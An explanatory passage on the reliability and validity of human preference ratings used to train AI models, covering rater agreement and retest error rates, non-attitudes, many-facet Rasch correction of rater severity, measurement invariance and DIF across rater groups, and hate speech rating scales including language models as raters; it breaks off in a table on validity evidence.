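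### How often raters agree with each other

The early RLHF papers reported agreement as raw percentages. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported that its training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from the same year, reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. If each of the two options was chosen equally often, these percentages correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.26, well below the COSMIN standard for a clinical measure.

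Recent agreement figures vary widely. NVIDIA's team got 0.89 after discarding the answers that agreed least, while the students comparing Anthropic's outputs reached 0.40 and the painting experts 0.37. Because the statistics and tasks differ, we can't tell from these figures whether feedback has become more reliable since 2022.

Raters can disagree with each other even when each one judges consistently. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate from 1 to 5 how similar two outputs were, first overall and then separately in meaning and in form. Each person saw three of the pairs twice, with the left and right outputs swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

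| Quality rated | Same score on repeat | Average change in points | Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

No score changed by more than one point when an item was repeated. Scores for meaning were the most repeatable but had the least agreement between raters, which suggests that people had consistent but different ideas of when two texts mean the same thing. But each row has only 24 repeats, and people may have remembered some of their scores from a dozen items earlier. Judging similarity is also a different task from saying which output one would rather receive.

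### Asking again after days or years

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a retest of preferences between outputs. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to their personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

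| First answer | Preferred the same output three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

One might have expected higher agreement, because these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. But the sample is tiny. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and the real interval is wider because the comparisons came from only ten people, each with their own habits. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction but could be chance. The scale also had a middle option, so in some of the 24 mismatches people may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice.

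The retest can be turned into an error rate with one assumption. Suppose each person has a true preference in each pair, and each answer has the same chance e of missing it, independently of the other answer. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting (1 − e)² + e² to 0.68 gives an error rate of e = 0.20, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04. One answer in five would then not match the rater's preference. If raters remembered and repeated some of their mistakes, the errors were not independent and the true rate is higher. The rate of outright reversals is lower if some of the mismatches were moves to the middle of the scale.

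By the same formula, two raters with identical preferences and a 16% error rate would agree on 73% of pairs, the figure from InstructGPT. That level of agreement could equally come from slightly careless raters who share the same preferences or from careful raters whose preferences differ.

The error rate also limits how accurately a reward model can predict raters' answers. With a 20% error rate, a model that knew every rater's true preference would match only 80% of their recorded answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on the "much better" pairs, because people were less consistent on the others. For the "much better" pairs, the formula gives an error rate of about 15% and a limit of about 85%. The paper's own reward model predicted 72.8% of choices, so it could probably have been improved, even though people repeated their own choices only slightly more often than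 that.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger retest on a different kind of judgement. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and the facts shuffled.

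People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the facts supported conflicting answers. Someone who does so 20% of the time would give the same answer on 68% of repeats, which is also the rate in the October 2026 retest. The two tasks were different, so the match is a coincidence, but it makes an error rate of 20% on hard comparisons more believable.

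The instability carried over into models trained on the answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and measured how closely its predictions matched those of the models from that person's other sessions. They then trained a separate neural network for each person. These networks made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models than for people who were stable in both. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of someone's values can't predict their slips.

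Slips don't explain all of the change, however. Over the sessions, many of the steadier people relied increasingly on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they believed. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which happened from people's choices alone, and suggest asking for their reasons too.

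Stated views look steadier over a longer period. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of PRISM's raters about two years later and showed them the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023. Of these raters, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. But agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing them again, and 46.8% edited the text when given the chance, usually slightly. A stricter test would have been to have them write a new description before seeing the old one, or rescore outputs from 2023. The raters judged new outputs in PRISM-X, so the study can't show whether their old ratings would have held up.

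In one study, participants talked to four models, then rated them from 0 to 100 and ranked them in the same sitting. The ratings and the ranking gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time, where chance would give about 25%. Kirk and colleagues use this figure as the human ceiling for simulated raters. GPT-4o, playing the part of each person, identified their favourite at most 40.1% of the time. The ceiling would probably have been lower if people had ranked the same conversations again after several weeks.

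### Answers with no preference behind them

The error-rate calculation assumes that a true preference exists. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same policy question months apart, gave answers with almost no relation to each other. They seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some RLHF data has the same problem, citing examples from PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to the same output.

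| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example | Scores | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
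| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | An output that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | An output agreeing that leaders of an insurrection can't be good people | 63, 85 | Train on it |

They propose identifying an answer's category by repeating the item later, rewording it, changing the order, and comparing answers to related items.

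The categories are useful because they need different remedies. Adding raters will help when people have a weak preference, but not when nobody has a view on the question. But the evidence for how common each category is looks much weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

Of 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so 57% is the share of non-attitudes among cases with large score differences, not among all ratings. They acknowledge in their appendix that the cases can't give a base rate. The classification also rests partly on the content. The researchers looked for non-attitudes where they could see no plausible basis for a preference, as with greetings, so it is unsurprising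 that they classed all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes.

A difference of 15 points is also not very large on this kind of scale. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 and just met COSMIN's minimum reliability of 0.70, a rater's repeated scores would still differ by 15 points or more about 44% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. PRISM's raters moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing a number, so even a rater with a firm opinion would find it hard to hit the same point twice.

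Raters also scored outputs side by side, so a plain "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might deserve a low score next to three warmer greetings and a high one next to three broken ones. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two outputs from the same model, which could easily have been identical for a simple pleasantry. If any of the 44 cases arose that way, the rater may have scored the copies differently to mark which one to continue with. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as made on separate occasions but don't report the time between them.

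A more basic problem is that the paper gives two overall rates of inconsistency for PRISM and doesn't reconcile them. The main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent, though according to an appendix only 65 of those 136 involved the same output. Another appendix, using the same similarity threshold, gives 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%). The researchers matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts, and PRISM's nearly 8,000 opening turns, with up to four different outputs each, would alone produce about 40,000 pairs with the same prompt. Most of the inconsistencies in the larger count are therefore probably cases of people giving different scores to different outputs, which is what they had been asked to do.

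In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The headline inconsistency rate is 35.7% (240 of 673 pairs of ratings). These ratings cover seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so they expected the ratings to differ. After they accounted for the expected direction, 78 pairs of ratings (11.6%) remained strongly inconsistent.

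The cleanest test is the three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers judged equivalent. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and one person gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The rate was 24.2% for the reactor pair, 22.2% for a pair about security research and 5.0% for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs. But the average rating differed by 15 points between the two reactor prompts, so raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers had not.

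### The harm labels that flip

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

A theme is a group of different prompts on one topic, such as self-harm. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. Most raters had ratios below 1, which is evidence against purely random answers. But no rater repeats a judgement, so the ratio doesn't measure test-retest reliability.

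Suppose two raters score five prompts in one theme, and for both of them a random set of five has an expected variance of 900:

| | Scores | Variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 95, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 7.5 | 0.01 |
| Second rater | 30, 50, 70, 90, 100 | 820 | 0.91 |

The first rater looks almost perfectly consistent because they score everything near the top of the scale. The second looks nearly random, but may be distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones and might give the same scores next month.

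Raters who were more inconsistent gave lower harm scores. The correlation between inconsistency and harm score was −0.65, and the two halves of the group differed by 13.2 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable raters are more permissive, but it may only mean that raters who score close to 100 have less room to vary. The abstract also attributes a 13-point change to filtering. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one of them moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

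The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total, 28, would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is where the figure comes from, filtering out the less consistent raters accounts for 17 flips, or about 11%. Keeping a random half of the raters might also flip close verdicts, but the appendix doesn't report that comparison.

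The ratings may still be unsound, but PRISM and PluriHarms were not designed as retests and can't show how many answers don't reflect a preference.

### When noise averages out

Developers can reasonably reply to all of these figures that they train on thousands of answers, so individual mistakes cancel out. This is correct if the errors are independent. When each rater has a 20% chance of error, the majority of three raters is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. Where only one rater judges each pair, the reward model averages out errors by learning from many similar pairs.

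Independent noise shrinks the gaps between the reward model's scores. If raters choose the better of two outputs 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the outputs 2.94 points apart, since ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If noisier raters choose it 80% of the time, the gap is 1.39. With enough data, the developer will still find the same ranking.

Noise becomes a problem when its amount depends on the content. Suppose raters choose the better output 95% of the time for code and 80% of the time for advice about losing a job. Even if the real differences in quality are equally large, the reward model will learn gaps about twice as large for code, and training will put more weight on code than on advice, although nobody decided that code matters more. Keswani and colleagues found that people waver more on harder cases, which suggests that noise does vary in this way.

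Averaging also doesn't remove errors that raters share, such as mistaking length for substance. In PRISM-X, the odds that people would choose a model's first output rose 57% with each additional 100 characters, though longer outputs may often have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that statisticians could build more elaborate noise models, but argue that none could recover a preference the rater never had.

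Averaging also doesn't help anyone who wants to learn about a single person. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight PRISM's raters gave to features such as length. But the typical rater held only six conversations, too few to estimate those weights well. Information about an individual improved predictions of their other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of all raters together improved them by 1.11 points.

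A developer can measure the noise at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. To judge an individual rater's consistency, they recommend at least 15–20 repeats, which is probably too few. If a rater matches 16 of 20 earlier answers, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the developer can't tell a careful rater from a mediocre one. Pooling all 500 repeats reduces the margin to about 4 points, which is precise enough to show whether judgements of advice are noisier than judgements of code.

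## Whether a score means the same from every rater

A rater can give the same answers a month later and still score everything a point lower than other raters. Repeated items can't reveal this, because both scores are equally low. Exam boards have the same problem when some examiners mark essays more strictly than others, and researchers have started to apply the exam boards' statistical models to ratings of AI outputs.

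### Separating the rater from the output

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two common rater habits, severity and centrality. A severe rater makes a model look worse than it is. Centrality is a preference for the middle of the scale, as when someone uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. When it is strong, it makes good and bad models look alike.

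The many-facet Rasch model estimates these habits along with the quality of the outputs. It treats a score as a series of steps up the scale. The log odds that a rater gives score k instead of the score just below it are

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where

- θ is the quality of the output;
- δ is the difficulty of the item, since good scores may be rarer for factual accuracy than for grammar;
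- α is the severity of the rater;
- τ_k is the threshold for score k, or how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k.

All four are in logits, units of log odds, and one logit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. A rater who is one logit stricter lowers the odds as much as an output that is one logit worse, so you can't tell from a single score whether the rater was strict or the output was poor. The Bradley-Terry model has a similar form, log(P_A / P_B) = a − b, but the rater's severity cancels out because the same person judges both outputs.

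Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 3 to score the completeness of advice for the person who lost their job. The item's difficulty is 0 and its thresholds are −1 and +1. A strict panel scores the list of actions, a lenient panel scores the informative output, and both panels score the consoling output.

| Output | Panel | Average score | θ − α | Severity (α) | Quality (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
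| Consoling | Strict | 1.6 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Consoling | Lenient | 2.4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| List of actions | Strict | 2.0 | 0 | +1 | **1** |
| Informative | Lenient | 2.4 | +1 | −1 | **0** |

The informative output has a higher average score than the list, 2.4 to 2.0. But the two panels gave the same consoling output 1.6 and 2.4, which correspond to −1 and +1 on the logit scale, so the panels must differ in severity by two logits. If we set their average severity to 0, the strict panel is at +1 and the lenient one at −1. Adding the strict panel's severity to its score for the list gives a quality of 0 + 1 = 1, and adding the lenient panel's severity to its score for the informative output gives 1 − 1 = 0, which reverses the ranking.

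Without the consoling output, we couldn't detect the difference between the panels from the scores. We could add any number c to the severity of the strict raters and to the quality of every output they scored, and the model would predict the same scores, because (θ + c) − (α + c) = θ − α. Raters therefore have to overlap in the outputs they score, but they don't all need to score the same ones. If Ana shares some outputs with Ben, and Ben shares others with Carla, we can compare Ana with Carla through Ben. A link that depends on one or two outputs is weak, because a quirk in how Ben judged them would distort the comparison. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with overlap across the pool.

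The model can capture centrality by giving each rater their own thresholds. If θ − α is 1 for an output, a rater with thresholds of −1 and +1 gives it the middle score 47% of the time, while a rater with thresholds of −3 and +3 does so 87% of the time. The second rater would need to see a far better output to be likely to give a 3.

### What happened to the ranking of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on ratings from a 2020 OpenAI experiment that used human feedback to train models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several kinds of model, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement, measured by weighted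 kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Most raters gave many 7s, but three were stricter, and one of them, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

The researchers ranked the sources in three ways: by average score, by a Rasch-type model that ignores raters, and by the many-facet model.

| Method | Leading models |
|---|---|
| Average score | T5, then a model trained on human-written news summaries, then the larger human-feedback model |
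| Model without raters | T5, then the larger human-feedback model |
| Many-facet model | Two human-feedback models, then T5 and the model trained on news summaries |

After the correction, the two human-feedback models also outranked the human writers. Strict raters, including Rater 10, had scored the larger model. The average scores are in points and the estimates are in logits, so the researchers compare only ranks and give no figure for how far any score moved.

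I would not use this result to decide which model wrote the best summaries.

The researchers fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a single model covering all of them. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, so the 19 scales must be linked before they can be compared, and the researchers don't explain how they were linked. The same rater's estimated severity also varied between sources, although the correction works best when severity is constant. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. It gives developers a good reason to check who rated what before they trust a close ranking.

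### Five people judging the safety of a chatbot

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) applied the same model to safety ratings from DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people judged 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. They randomly selected five raters and 100 conversations. Each rater had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six items, such as whether the conversation contained harmful content, bias or misinformation.

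The raters' severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a spread of 2.49. Since e^2.49 is about 12, the least severe rater had about 12 times the most severe rater's odds of moving up a category on the same conversation and item. Severity here means a tendency to give low scores, and a higher score means more harm, so the most severe rater hardly ever reported any harm and a safety team would call that rater lenient.

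Pairs of raters gave identical answers only 28% to 63% of the time, yet each rater was consistent by their own standard. A fit statistic, which compares a rater's answers with the model's predictions, ranged from 0.89 to 1.16 across the five raters. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.5 to 1.5 is acceptable. A low kappa alone would not have shown whether the raters were careless or applied different standards.

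The analysis also exposed two problems with the questionnaire. "Unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three options worked more like two. The six items also didn't all measure the same quality. Niu and colleagues cite an average correlation of −0.14 between the items' residuals (the variation the model didn't explain) and suggest that raters saw some harms as opposites. That interpretation is doubtful, because the residuals of six items have an average correlation of about −0.2 even when the items share one dimension. The poor fit of a one-factor model is better evidence. If the items measure several things, one severity figure per rater is too simple, since a person may be strict about bias and relaxed about misinformation.

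### From single raters to groups

Differences between individual raters tend to average out in a large pool, but differences between groups may not. If a developer hires most of its raters in one country, the model learns that country's interpretation of "helpful".

Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead*, give the formal definition in a paper about AI systems taking personality tests. If X is the answer, ξ the construct and g the group, then

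F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, once we know how someone stands on the construct, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. For raters, ξ is how helpful they find the output.

Researchers usually test this in stages with a simple model of each item:

answer = ν + λξ + noise

Here λ, the loading, is how strongly the answer follows the construct, and ν, the intercept, is the starting level.

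| Level of invariance | What must be the same in every group | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | Warmth is part of helpfulness in Group A but a separate quality in Group B |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | When an output seems one point more helpful, answers rise by 1 in Group A and 0.5 in Group B |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (ν) | Both groups find an output equally helpful, but Group A answers 4 and Group B answers 3.5 |

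Only scalar invariance makes it safe to compare the groups' average scores.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem in a single item. In uniform DIF, one group gives higher answers at every level of the construct, as when intercepts differ. In non-uniform DIF, the gap between the groups changes with the level, as when loadings differ.

### Testing one item

Logistic regression is a common test for DIF. For a yes/no item, the researcher fits

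log(P(yes) / P(no)) = b₀ + b₁M + b₂G + b₃(M × G)

M is a matching score from the other items, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The DIF is uniform if b₂ differs from zero but b₃ doesn't, and non-uniform if b₃ does.

Suppose raters in two countries answer several yes/no items about advice on losing a job, and the developer suspects that the item "Does this output treat the person with respect?" means something different to raters in each country. The developer matches raters by how many of the other items they answered "yes", with 100 different raters from each country at each count.

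| "Yes" on other items | Group A: "yes" to respect | Group B: "yes" to respect | Group B if DIF were non-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 12 | 38 |
| 2 | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| 3 | 73 | 50 | 62 |

In the Group B column, the log odds are about one logit lower than Group A's at every level, so b₂ is about −1 and b₃ about 0. Group B raters who like an output as much as Group A raters do have 0.37 times the odds of calling it respectful. McFadden's R², which measures how much better a model predicts the answers than a constant would, rises from 0.095 with the matching score alone to 0.132 with the group added. The increase of 0.037 is above COSMIN's limit of 0.02, so the item fails. In the last column, the groups agree in the middle, but the item separates good outputs from bad ones less sharply in Group B.

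### Why one overall question can't be tested

Now suppose the developer had asked only "How helpful is this output?", and Group A gave the consoling output an average of 4 while Group B gave it 3. In the model above,

gap between groups = difference in ν + λ × (difference in ξ)

provided the loadings are equal. The gap of one point could come entirely from the item, entirely from what the groups think of the output, or from any mixture. Collecting more answers measures the gap more precisely but doesn't divide it.

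Separating a real difference of opinion between groups from a difference in how the items work takes several items, including some "anchor items" that work the same way in both groups. Choosing the anchors is somewhat circular, because a test for differential item functioning (DIF) can only show that an item is out of line with the rest. If every item were harsher in Group B's language, none would stand out, and the effect of the wording would look like a real difference of opinion. Developers therefore need outside reasons to trust the anchors, such as interviews or items about plain facts.

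Adding items helps less if raters don't judge them separately. The guest editorial *Rater effects* describes the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences the score on every criterion. A rater who likes an output may call it accurate, warm and complete without checking any of the three.

Most preference datasets record a single choice per pair, so nobody can test them for invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues write that such a test requires information about the raters and several items for each construct.

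No published study appears to have tested whether preference data for AI assistants are invariant across groups of raters. DICES is better suited to such a test than most datasets, because its 123 raters were balanced by gender and ethnicity and all judged the same conversations on many items. But it covers safety rather than preferences, and the five raters in Niu's analysis were too few to compare groups.

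### The Measuring Hate Speech scale

The most thorough use of these methods on text is a hate speech scale developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Its raters labelled social media comments written by people rather than choosing between an assistant's outputs, so the effects may differ in size for the human feedback that trains AI.

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) first defined the construct as eight levels. Support for genocide is at the top, followed by violence, dehumanisation, hostility, bias, neutral speech, supportive speech and counterspeech, which answers hate speech and tries to undermine it. Ten items cover this range: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment is hate speech overall.

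About 10,000 people in the United States rated 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each person received 20 new comments and 6 from a reference set that the researchers had chosen to illustrate the levels. Four people rated each new comment. The reference comments and the overlap on new ones linked all the raters in a single network, so the model could compare people who shared no new comments.

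The researchers then fitted the many-facet model four times, each time removing more low-quality raters and merging answer options that raters didn't distinguish. The genocide item, for example, went from five options to two. The results mostly followed the theory, but counterspeech was supposed to score lowest, and the published example scored −0.82, well above the supportive example at −2.99. These are only two comments, but a reply that quotes or describes hatred may well look more hateful than a friendly message.

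Kennedy and colleagues reject agreement between raters as the main test of quality. Under the model, if one person is much stricter than another, they should give different answers to the same comment, but each rater's strictness must stay constant. Raters can also agree because they share a prejudice, so a high kappa does not rule out bias.

They also write that Rasch models satisfy the requirements of invariant measurement. This is true of the model, which gives each item the same difficulty for everyone, but whether real raters behave that way has to be tested with data.

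#### Do raters judge comments about their own group differently?

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, examined part of that question. They fitted the model once to comments about Black people and once to comments about white people, keeping the item difficulties fixed. This gave 4,276 raters two severities each, and the difference is the rater's lean:

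lean = severity for comments about white people − severity for comments about Black people

A positive lean means the person sees hatefulness more readily in comments about Black people. The median was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. Since e^0.35 = 1.42, the typical Black rater had 42% higher odds of moving up a category when an equally hateful comment was about Black people. The typical white rater's odds were 3% lower, which is almost no difference.

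Leans also varied with political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not with income or education. The groups overlapped widely, and most individual raters showed no significant lean, partly because each had judged only a few such comments. The finding therefore applies to groups but is a poor guide to any one person.

Agreement statistics did not reveal the pattern. Krippendorff's alpha was about the same among Black raters, among white raters and in the whole pool. Raters can agree moderately well within each group even when the two groups differ from each other.

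This tests for differential rater functioning, where a rater's severity depends on what they are rating. It doesn't test whether each item works the same way for Black and white raters, and one example suggests that some items may not. Black raters scored the same racist insult higher than white raters did for disrespect, insult, humiliation and hate speech, while the two groups agreed about violence.

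#### Language models on the same scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on the human scale. It kept the comment scores and item difficulties from the human data and estimated each model's severity. All nine models reported hatefulness more readily than the median person.

The difference between the models and people depended on the item, which is differential item functioning (DIF). Given their overall severity, all nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they were mostly more reluctant than expected to report dehumanisation, violence or genocide. Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 departed significantly from the human pattern. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the severe items more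 literally than people do and the general label more broadly. A developer who compared models with people on the general label alone would overestimate how much harsher the models are.

Other checks found further differences:

- **Question order.** Putting the genocide item first and sentiment last made four models significantly less ready to report hatefulness. Their odds of moving up a category fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. These were the four least capable models of the nine.
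- **Target of the comment.** In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, the model was significantly more or less ready to report hatefulness than its overall severity predicted. All nine were readier to do so for comments about Muslims.
- **Use of the scale.** The models agreed well on the violence item, with an alpha of 0.76, but did not use its five options in a sensible order.

A departure from the human scale isn't necessarily a mistake, because that scale reflects the judgement of American crowdworkers in 2019 and 2020.

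The study shows that scores from an instrument built for people can mean something different when language models fill it in, which matters to developers who use models as judges.

### Different values or a different reading?

Suppose raters in one country prefer the consoling output and raters in another prefer the list of actions. They may want different things from a chatbot, or they may want the same things but understand "helpful" differently, perhaps because the translated word is closer in meaning to "kind".

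A test for DIF can't show whether two groups of raters have different values or use a word differently. If the groups agree on which output is warm and which is practical but disagree on which is helpful, the "helpful" item will show DIF in either case. Sühr and colleagues say more generally that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Other evidence can help to tell which.

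| Evidence | If the groups differ in values | If they read the question differently |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about the question | They explain it the same way and reach different verdicts | They explain it differently |
| A definition in the question | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| Beliefs measured separately | The gap follows beliefs about what matters | The gap follows language, instructions or knowledge |
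| What people choose for themselves | They pick different outputs | They pick similar outputs |

The definition is the easiest to test by experiment. Suppose 70% of raters in Group A and 40% in Group B choose the list when asked which output is more helpful. The developer then gives a random half of each group a clearer question, which explains that "helpful" covers anything that would leave the person better off, emotionally or financially. If the shares among those raters are 65% and 55%, the gap has fallen from 30 points to 10, and about two thirds of the original gap came from how raters read the question. If the shares stay at 70% and 40%, the groups probably weigh comfort and practicality differently.

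The definition must leave that weighing to the rater. Asking raters "Which output contains more practical steps?" would make the groups agree at once, but only because the question no longer covers anything they disagree on.

The hate speech studies show how hard the question is to settle. The typical Black rater may have noticed insults that others missed, cared more about them, or had a lower threshold for calling something "disrespectful". Kennedy's team underlined known slurs and noted the group each might target, so that raters' answers would depend less on whether they knew the word, but nobody ran the study without the notes for comparison. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) addressed the question more directly by measuring raters' beliefs about matters such as free speech and racism, and linked those beliefs to how toxic they found a text. This suggests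 that values are part of the explanation, though a belief about free speech could also affect what someone takes "toxic" to mean.

The Berkeley group changed its term for rater severity. In 2020 Kennedy and colleagues called it "survey interpretation bias", which implies that raters misread the items. By 2022 Sachdeva and colleagues, including Kennedy, used the term "sensitivity" and avoided "bias" because there is no agreed true answer.

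The right response depends on why the groups' scores differ. If the groups have different values, Ghafouri and colleagues consider it appropriate to personalise models, and a developer could also train one model that represents several views. If the groups read the question differently, the developer should fix the question. Personalising a model for people who took "helpful" to mean "kind" could leave them with sympathy and no benefit deadline, though they wanted to know the deadline as much as anyone. Rewording a question until people with different values agree hides a disagreement that will still exist among the model's users.

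### Can a correction erase a minority's judgement?

Correcting for severity raises the same issue. Suppose one of four raters belongs to a group that a comment attacks and reports hatefulness more readily than the others. The model assigns that rater a low severity and counts their "yes" as weaker evidence. If the rater sees real harm that the others miss, the correction discounts the best-informed judgment. Niu and colleagues argue that differences between safety raters may reflect legitimate views that a developer ought to keep.

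One reply is that majority voting, the usual alternative, is worse because it leaves no record of the fourth rater's answer, whereas the Rasch model stores each rater's severity where anyone can examine it. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) describes severity as the rater's perspective and proposes feeding it to a prediction model, which can then estimate how stricter or more lenient people would see a comment.

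Correcting for severity keeps the order of each rater's judgements, because severity is one number per rater and subtracting it shifts all of that person's judgements by the same amount. If someone is unusually sensitive only to comments about their own group, the correction can't remove that pattern, but an extra term like the one Sachdeva and colleagues used can reveal it.

This reply works for rankings but not for cut-offs. Where the zero lies doesn't affect which of two comments scores worse, but it matters when a developer removes every comment above a certain score. Setting the average rater's severity to zero then makes the majority's threshold the standard, and statistics can't justify that choice.

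*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that allows different groups of raters to have different scales. Ten people judged whether each of 3,000 comments about immigration was racist. The strictest labeled 1,575 comments racist and the most lenient 379. The model groups raters by their patterns of answers and estimates the number of groups from the data. It found two groups, each with its own scale of racism, and the scales had a correlation of 0.60. The groups disagreed most about politically charged language, which some people see as opinion and others as hate speech.

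A correlation of 0.60 means that the two scales share only 36% of their variance, so no single adjustment for severity could turn one into the other. With ten raters, the groups are uncertain, and the model doesn't show whether they differ in values or in what they take "racist" to mean. But a developer who has both scores for each comment can find the comments on which the groups disagree and interview a few people from each group about them before deciding whether to rewrite the question or keep both answers.

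## Validity: whether high scores track what people need

Raters in every country may understand a question, apply the same standard and give the same answer a month later, yet still prefer a reassuring output with the wrong benefit deadline to a plain one with the right deadline. Statistics calculated from their scores alone would not reveal this, so the developer has to compare the scores with other evidence.

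### Four kinds of comparison

Clinical researchers mainly make four comparisons. The last column applies each to advice for the person who lost their job on Friday.

| Evidence | What researchers check | In medicine | For feedback on an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Scores correlate with other measures of the same or a related quality | Patients who report trouble walking also walk more slowly in a test | Outputs that raters find helpful also do well when an employment lawyer checks them for completeness |
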